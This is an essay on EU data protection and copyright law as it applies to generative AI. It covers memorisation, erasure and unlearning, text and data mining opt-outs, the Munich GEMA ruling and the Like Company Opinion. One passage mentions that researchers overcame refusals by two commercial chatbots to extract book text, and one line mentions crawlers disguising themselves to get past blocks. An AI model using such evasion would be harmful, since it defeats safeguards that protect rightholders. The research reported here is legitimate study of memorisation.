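1. There must be a technical means of linking information in the model to a person. Memorisation can supply one, as can attacks that reconstruct training data.
2. The company that holds the model must be likely to use that means. Internal policies and technical restrictions can make this unlikely.
3. Someone must decide whether illegal means count. The authors think they should, because people need protection against illegal attacks in particular.

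Hamburg's data protection authority took the opposite view in July 2024. It argued that a language model breaks text into tokens and keeps only statistical relations between them, so storing the model is not processing personal data. On this view, people could still exercise their rights over the system's inputs and outputs. The authority also argued that illegal methods of extraction do not count when deciding whether a model contains personal data.

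*Breyer* supports Hamburg's position on illegal means, because the Court said that a means is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it. "Generative AI in EU Law" has a good policy argument, but the courts would have to change their position to adopt it. The legality of the means matters less if a model reveals someone's address in reply to an ordinary, lawful question.

Hamburg's technical argument, that a model contains no readable sentences, is weaker. A compressed file contains none either, yet it still stores the text. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, Borkar and colleagues (2025) continued training existing models on text that included email addresses and checked at intervals which addresses the models had memorised. In some settings, up to a third of the memorised addresses became retrievable only after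 the model was trained on similar ones later. Adding more addresses increased the memorisation of others by as much as 7.5 times, and removing some caused the model to memorise others. These models were much smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, so the rates may not apply there. But the experiment shows that a developer can't test a model once and assume that the result still holds after further training.

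In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB chose a case-by-case test. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both that someone could extract training data about individuals from it and that a user could obtain such data through queries, even unintentionally. The EDPB considers all means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. This is stricter than the paper's second step, which covers only the company holding the model. The EDPB's reading is closer to the GDPR, whose Recital 26 also mentions means used by "another person". A developer with a public chatbot therefore can't call its model anonymous just because its own staff would never try to extract personal data from it.

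In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), an EU agency that deals with failing banks had collected comments from people affected by a bank's collapse, replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court of Justice held that such data can be personal for the agency, which holds the key, but not for a recipient that cannot reasonably identify anyone. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation take the same approach, as Chatzitheodorou explains in *It's all 'relative'*. The Council's position would add a similar rule for pseudonymised data to the GDPR.

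By the same reasoning, a developer may hold personal data while a customer using the same model does not. This argument is stronger for a customer that uses the model only through a filtered service than for one that downloads the weights. Deloitte lacked a key that the agency kept, but whoever downloads a model may receive both the memorised data and the means to extract it.

Developers could also try to build models that memorise almost nothing about any one person. Novelli and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise so that no single record has much effect on the result. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

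Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

δ is a very small allowance for failure. With ε = 0.1, a record can raise the probability of a result by up to about 11%, ignoring δ. With ε = 8, the factor is nearly 3,000, which by itself guarantees little. Google's VaultGemma, a 2025 model with a billion parameters, reached ε = 2, and its developers detected no memorisation. But it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier, and its guarantee protects each stretch of 1,024 tokens, not each person, so someone whose address appears on hundreds of pages gets much less protection. The paper is inconsistent here, since it also warns that differential privacy gives only limited protection in language models.

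### Ben asks for erasure

Suppose Ben asks the developer to erase both the false accusation of theft and a true statement that he was once treated for alcoholism, which the chatbot repeats from an old forum post.

If the model isn't personal data, Ben can still act against the chatbot's answers, the developer's copy of the forum post and any stored conversations about him. The developer can delete the post from its training set and filter the answers, but it doesn't have to change the model's weights. A filter can be too crude to correct a mistake. In 2024, noyb complained that ChatGPT gave a public figure the wrong date of birth. OpenAI had reportedly said that it could block information about the person but not correct the date.

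If the model is personal data, the right to erasure in Article 17 extends to the weights. Ben has to show a ground for erasure, such as unlawful processing, and the health information gives him a strong one because Article 9 protects it. The developer needs a legal basis for keeping and running the model, and so does any company that downloads it, if the model is also personal data in that company's hands. Novelli and colleagues fear demands to delete whole models. Opinion 28/2024 allows an authority to order this only if it is proportionate. Deleting a model would hardly be proportionate for a single forum post that the developer can suppress in other ways.

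Novelli and colleagues place some hope in machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the whole model. Retraining from scratch without the forum post would certainly remove its influence, but would take a great deal of computation. Methods that need less computation adjust the existing weights, and they often hide information instead of removing it. Zhang and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), tested methods designed to keep the rest of the model useful. The models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After the researchers stored the weights at lower precision, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. A developer can therefore use such methods to make a disclosure less likely, but can't honestly promise Ben that the information is gone.

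Unlearning helps even less with the accusation of theft, because nobody wrote that Ben was a thief and so there is no record whose influence the developer could remove. The model produced the claim by combining patterns from other text. The developer can instead block the claim, train the model not to make accusations about private individuals, or have it retrieve information from reliable sources before answering.

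Novelli and colleagues would require correction only for significant inaccuracies that substantially affect someone. Ben lost his job over the accusation, so it easily meets that threshold. If the chatbot also got his birthday wrong, he probably couldn't demand a correction. They compare this rule with a 2013 German ruling on Google's autocomplete, under which a search engine can be liable if it fails to take reasonable steps against suggestions that seriously infringe someone's rights.

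The threshold is a sensible guide to which complaints an authority should pursue first, but it is doubtful as an interpretation of the GDPR. "Generative AI in EU Law" relies on Recital 39, but this recital calls for "every reasonable step" to correct or delete inaccurate data, and the right to rectification in Article 16 has no minimum level of harm. Recital 4, which says that data protection must be balanced against other rights, would support the threshold better. A wrong birthday can also do harm if an employer uses it to match Ben with someone else's criminal record. The threshold is irrelevant to the statement about Ben's alcoholism, because that statement is true and his complaint is about privacy.

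### Automated decisions

If an employer uses a language model to rank applicants, Article 22 may also apply. It generally prohibits decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing, unless the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a specific law allows it. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Novelli and colleagues infer that a model's ranking of applicants can count too, even if a manager approves it. The inference is sound if the manager merely follows the ranking, but weaker if the manager reads the applications and sometimes departs from it. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have changed Article 22, but according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council's first draft dropped those changes.

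## Copyright: may models be trained on protected works, and who answers for the output?

Unlike the GDPR, copyright law has an exception for text and data mining. Novelli and colleagues think it can cover the training of language models, but have four reservations. The EU's Court of Justice is now considering its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian publisher accuses Google of using its news articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot and to answer users' questions.

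Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court independently, delivered his Opinion on 3 November 2026. It does not bind the judges, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advises the Court to treat the questions about training as inadmissible. Nothing shows that Google trained its models on Like Company's articles, and the publisher relies on a right that covers only the "online use" of press publications, which in his view does not include training. He discusses training anyway, but warns that some of his views on it are provisional. If the judges take his advice, national courts will have to keep deciding whether training is lawful.

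### The exception for text and data mining

Authors have the exclusive right to authorise the reproduction of their works, even temporarily or in part. Developers usually copy works into a dataset, format them and process them during training and testing, as Verfassungsblog (2025) explains. They therefore need permission or an exception, and asking every rightholder is as impractical as asking everyone for consent under the GDPR.

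Article 4 of the Copyright Directive allows anyone, including companies, to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. The directive defines mining as any automated technique for analysing text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Novelli and colleagues argue that training involves such analysis, although it probably also goes further.

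Rightholders can draw a substantial argument from that last qualification. The EU adopted the exception in 2019, before anyone sold chatbots, and a researcher who mines novels to study word use doesn't then sell a system that writes novels. Hoffmann (2025), in *Technological Determination of AI-Relevant Press and Copyright Law*, also finds that the exception has had difficulty keeping pace with technology. But Szpunar examined the exception's wording, context and purpose and concluded that it generally covers training.

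He still requires lawful access. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), developers may not use obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (large online collections of pirated books). A developer that trained on pirated novels therefore couldn't rely on the exception, even if the novelists had never opted out.

### Opt-outs and crawlers

Rightholders can withdraw their works from commercial mining by reserving their rights "in an appropriate manner", which for online content means in machine-readable form. Novelli and colleagues infer that developers need software that can analyse a website's terms and conditions. They note that website owners can block GPTBot, the program OpenAI uses to collect web pages, but warn that other crawlers may disguise themselves to get past such blocks.

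Two German courts considered whether a ban in ordinary language is enough to opt out. LAION, a non-profit organisation in Hamburg, published a dataset of links to billions of images with descriptions. It downloaded the images to check that the descriptions matched. One was by the photographer Robert Kneschke and came from an agency whose terms prohibited automated downloading. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim under a separate exception for scientific research, which has no opt-out. The court also suggested that a ban in ordinary language might count as machine-readable, since AI can read it.

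The Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. It held that the general exception covered LAION too, because software could not reliably act on such a ban in 2021, when LAION made the copy. That reasoning would help a developer less if it scraped the same page today, because a language model can easily read the terms. Neither court decided whether the exception covers training, since LAION had only built a dataset. The Higher Regional Court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

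Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Szpunar also treats the opt-out as a limit on training. When the form of the opt-out is uncertain, authors can't tell whether they are protected and developers can't tell what they may use. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta funded, therefore argues for standardised, machine-readable opt-outs. In December 2025 the Commission opened a consultation on which technical formats developers should have to recognise.

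Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires a copyright policy that includes using state-of-the-art technology to find and respect opt-outs. Novelli and colleagues welcome this and say that commercial training without a system for doing this typically amounts to systematic infringement. The inference is fair for any developer that copies much of the web, because some pages will certainly carry an opt-out.

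The copyright chapter of the Code of Practice turns the duty into specific commitments. Signatories promise to follow robots.txt, a file listing the pages a website's owner does not want crawled, and other widely used formats. They also promise not to bypass paywalls or crawl sites that authorities have identified as persistent large-scale infringers, and to give rightholders a contact for complaints. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

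But robots.txt applies to websites, so a novelist can't use it to protect long quotations from her book on someone else's fan site. Blocking crawlers today also doesn't remove her text from a model trained last year. The public summary of training content is of little help to her, because under the Commission's template larger developers have to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, measured by amount of content, but not individual works.

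Many developers train outside the EU, where the Copyright Directive may not apply to the copying. A recital in the AI Act says a provider that sells a model in the EU must have a copyright policy, no matter where it trained the model. But this duty doesn't by itself give a novelist a claim for copies a company made in Texas.

### Keeping and changing the copies

Developers may keep their copies only "for as long as is necessary for the purposes of text and data mining". Novelli and colleagues fear that a court could interpret mining as covering only training, so that a developer would have to delete the works before validating and testing the model. They recommend a broader interpretation that includes validation and testing.

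The narrow reading would cause an even more basic difficulty than "Generative AI in EU Law" describes. Developers normally validate a model on text kept out of its training, because success on familiar text proves little. If validation fell outside the exception, they would have no right to copy that text in the first place. A sensible court should avoid this result, since nobody can tell whether an analysis has found real patterns without checking it on new material. Szpunar's view that the exception covers copying for the purposes of training also supports a broader reading. Keeping the whole collection for years in case a future model needs it would be harder to justify.

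Novelli and colleagues also point out that the exception mentions reproductions and extractions but not modifications, though developers often have to change a work's format before they can train on it. This looks like the least serious of their concerns, because Szpunar analyses the stages before training as acts of reproduction, which the exception can cover. EU law has no general right of adaptation for literary works, so any remaining problem lies mostly in national law. Germany has already exempted changes that are purely technical and necessary for mining, which would not include translating a novel to enlarge a training set.

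### Models that compete with their sources

Every exception in the Copyright Directive must also pass the three-step test from international treaties. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, may not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and may not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests. Novelli and colleagues infer that the mining exception cannot justify copying that leads to products which replace the works or compete strongly with them, and they add that many AI products arguably do this.

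Szpunar disagrees. He works through all three steps and finds that training is a special case, does not conflict with normal exploitation and does not unreasonably prejudice rightholders. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), the competition scholar Thibault Schrepel lists the Opinion's assumptions about markets. According to Schrepel, Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. But Szpunar also observes that copyright doesn't protect anyone against competition as such, and that licensing works one by one would be expensive.

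The dispute is largely about what counts as normal exploitation of a novel. If it includes selling licences for training, free training conflicts with it by definition. But then almost any exception would fail once someone began to charge for the use it permits. If normal exploitation means selling the novel to readers, rightholders have to show that people buy fewer novels because of AI. Crime stories generated by a model compete with those of existing crime writers, but so do stories by new authors who learned the craft by reading those writers.

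The rightholders' best reply is that AI can produce crime novels on a scale no human author can match, and a flood of cheap ones could ruin writers even if none of the books copied a sentence. In *Kadrey v Meta* (2025), a US judge took this possibility seriously under the American doctrine of fair use, but the writers who sued lost because they had no meaningful evidence of the harm. European rightholders would probably need such evidence too.

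Novelli and colleagues leave open whether courts should apply the three-step test to individual uses or the test only limits what legislatures may exempt. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, argues for assessing each case separately. Under that approach, a company that trained a model on one publisher's textbooks to replace them could fail the test even if Szpunar is right about training in general.

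### Does a trained model contain copies?

A language model consists of numbers, but that doesn't settle whether it contains a copy of a book. Suppose that a model gives each correct next token the probability p. The chance that it will write a passage of n tokens word for word is then

Pr(exact passage) = pⁿ

A model that has learned only an author's style might give each correct token a probability of 20%, so its chance of producing an exact 50-token passage is about 1 in 10³⁵. At 99% per token, the chance is about 60%. So if a model reproduces a long passage exactly, and the user did not supply the text, the model's weights almost certainly hold the information needed to write it.

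In January 2026 researchers at Stanford and Yale published a test of how much of a book four commercial models could return in long, nearly exact blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, a figure that London Freelance Branch's *More proof that ‘AI’ copies unlawfully* treats as proof of copying. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 76.8%, Grok 3 returned 70.3% and GPT-4.1 returned 4%. The settings differed between models, so the numbers are not a ranking, and the researchers had to overcome refusals by Claude and GPT-4.1. The web contains many copies of *Harry Potter*, so a model may well have memorised far less of an obscure novel.

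GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued OpenAI in the Munich Regional Court over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in reply to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the court held that OpenAI had copied the lyrics when it put them into the training data and again when the model memorised them. The court found that the mining exception could cover copies that a developer makes for analysis, but not complete lyrics that remain in the model afterwards. It ordered OpenAI to stop infringing, disclose information and pay damages. The judgment was open to appeal.

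Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that the court drew broad conclusions about training from a selection of screenshots. This is a fair objection to any general claim about what models store, but it is less convincing for the nine songs, because a model is extremely unlikely to write well-known lyrics by chance.

The IPKat post offers developers a different defence, that memorised text is an incidental inclusion, which EU law allows for things like a painting in the background of a film. The Munich court rejected this defence. The comparison is poor because ChatGPT's users could ask for the lyrics and get them, whereas a film viewer has no way to request the painting by itself.

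A week before the Munich judgment, the English High Court held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the photographs. That court applied UK law and had no comparable evidence of memorised works. The two results are easier to reconcile if the answer depends on the work, since one model can contain a copy of a famous song but not of a little-known photograph. Szpunar also considers the trained model separately from the copies made before and during training. But he reads the exception less restrictively than the Munich court, and thinks it generally permits the reproductions that training involves.

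If the weights of an openly available model contain a copy of a song, everyone in the EU who downloads them makes another copy, even if the developer trained the model lawfully in another country.

### Who is liable for an infringing answer?

Novelli and colleagues would judge infringement by comparing a model's output with the original work, as a court does when one human author accuses another of copying. The output infringes if it reproduces or adapts protected expression without permission. Copyright generally doesn't protect style, so a user may ask for a novel in the style of Dr. Seuss. A story about one of his characters is riskier, because copyright can protect characters.

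If an answer infringes copyright, the authors think the user is liable first, because the user's prompt produces the copy. Developers may be liable too, and the authors borrow three duties for them from *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), in which the Court of Justice decided when platforms are directly liable for what their users upload. A platform must quickly remove infringing material that it specifically knows about. If it knows or should know in a general way that users are infringing, it must take the technical measures expected of a diligent operator. It must not knowingly promote infringement or provide tools meant for it. A chatbot developer would therefore have to block a song after a complaint and filter the chatbot's answers for memorised text, and could not advertise it as a way to read novels for free.

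The duties are sensible, but the order of liability is doubtful. Someone who uploads a film to YouTube has the film and knows what it is. But a shopkeeper might ask a chatbot for a birthday verse, print it on cards and sell them without knowing that it comes from a famous song. Under the paper's rule, she would be liable first, though only the developer could have checked the verse against the training data. The Munich court held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers because OpenAI had chosen the training data and ran the model, while the users had entered only simple prompts. That reasoning fits the shopkeeper's case better. The paper's rule makes more sense for a user who names a novel and keeps rewording the request until the chatbot reproduces the text.

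Szpunar also focuses on the provider. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), he considers a chatbot's provider responsible if infringement is inherent in its business model or if the provider has not taken suitable measures to counter infringement credibly and effectively. These conditions are close to the *Cyando* duties, so the paper anticipated his approach well, although he applies it to press publishers' rights. Signatories of the Code of Practice have similarly committed to using technical safeguards against infringing output.

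### Chatbots that retrieve the news

A chatbot can also copy an article its model was never trained on, if it searches the web and writes its answer from the pages it finds. Novelli and colleagues recommend this technique, retrieval-augmented generation, to reduce false answers, but do not discuss its copyright risks. Like Company's claim mostly concerns answers produced this way. It relies on Article 15 of the Copyright Directive, which gives press publishers a right over online uses of their publications, separate from the journalists' copyright.

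Publishers complain that chatbots take their articles without payment and give readers a reason not to visit their sites. A ruling against Google could require it to pay fees, which Kitson (2026) describes in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may* as a possible lifeline for online media.

In Szpunar's view, a chatbot's provider can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot gets around a paywall or another effective technical barrier, or if its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. He rejects Google's argument that publishers who leave articles open to all have implicitly agreed to this use. But facts remain free to use, because the right protects the investment in a publication and gives no one a monopoly on the news.

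Like Company would probably lose on its own example. A user asked Gemini to summarise an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo recounts that Gemini added a pool, its exact dimensions and complaints from critics, none of which were in the article. An accurate summary in different words would often be lawful too, yet the publisher could lose just as many readers to it. Szpunar's test therefore doesn't cover much of the economic harm that publishers complain about.

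Szpunar believes that publishers can protect themselves by bargaining, because they can block chatbots and sue when their articles are recognisable in the answers, and because chatbots need those articles to report the news accurately. Schrepel disagrees. By his count, 34 of the Opinion's 239 points make assumptions about the market, 18 of them without a source, and Szpunar cites none of the five competition authorities that have examined relations between publishers and Google since 2020. Szpunar himself notes that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may become less visible in search results. If one newspaper blocks the bots, Google can still answer a user's question from another.

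Google offers publishers a setting that keeps their pages out of Gemini without removing them from search, which weakens the criticism as it applies to the chatbot in this case. The setting doesn't cover the AI summaries on Google's search page, so the criticism still applies to them. Schrepel's point about replaceable publishers is more serious, and Szpunar's own rule strengthens it. If anyone may use facts, a local news site gains little by refusing access once a competitor has reported the same story. A newspaper with exclusive investigations is in a better position. The Commission is already investigating Google's conduct under competition law, which is better suited than copyright to dealing with unequal bargaining power.

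### Who owns what a model produces?

Novelli and colleagues think neither copyright nor patent law protects output that a model produces largely by itself. Copyright requires an author's own intellectual creation, and patent offices require a human inventor. A person who uses a model as a tool can own the result if it reflects their free and creative choices, but writing a prompt or correcting a few words is probably not enough. In 2025, a US appeals court likewise confirmed that a machine cannot be an author.

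Some scholars would protect output even when no human made the creative choices, to reward the investment behind it. The paper suggests treating the model like an employee. In most EU countries the employer holds the rights to what employees create at work, so a business that uses a model could hold the rights to the model's output. The analogy fails because an employer acquires rights in something a human created. Without a human creator, there is no copyright to transfer. A legislature that wants to reward the investment could create a separate, shorter right, as the EU did for databases, but it would first need evidence that companies produce too little AI-generated material without one.
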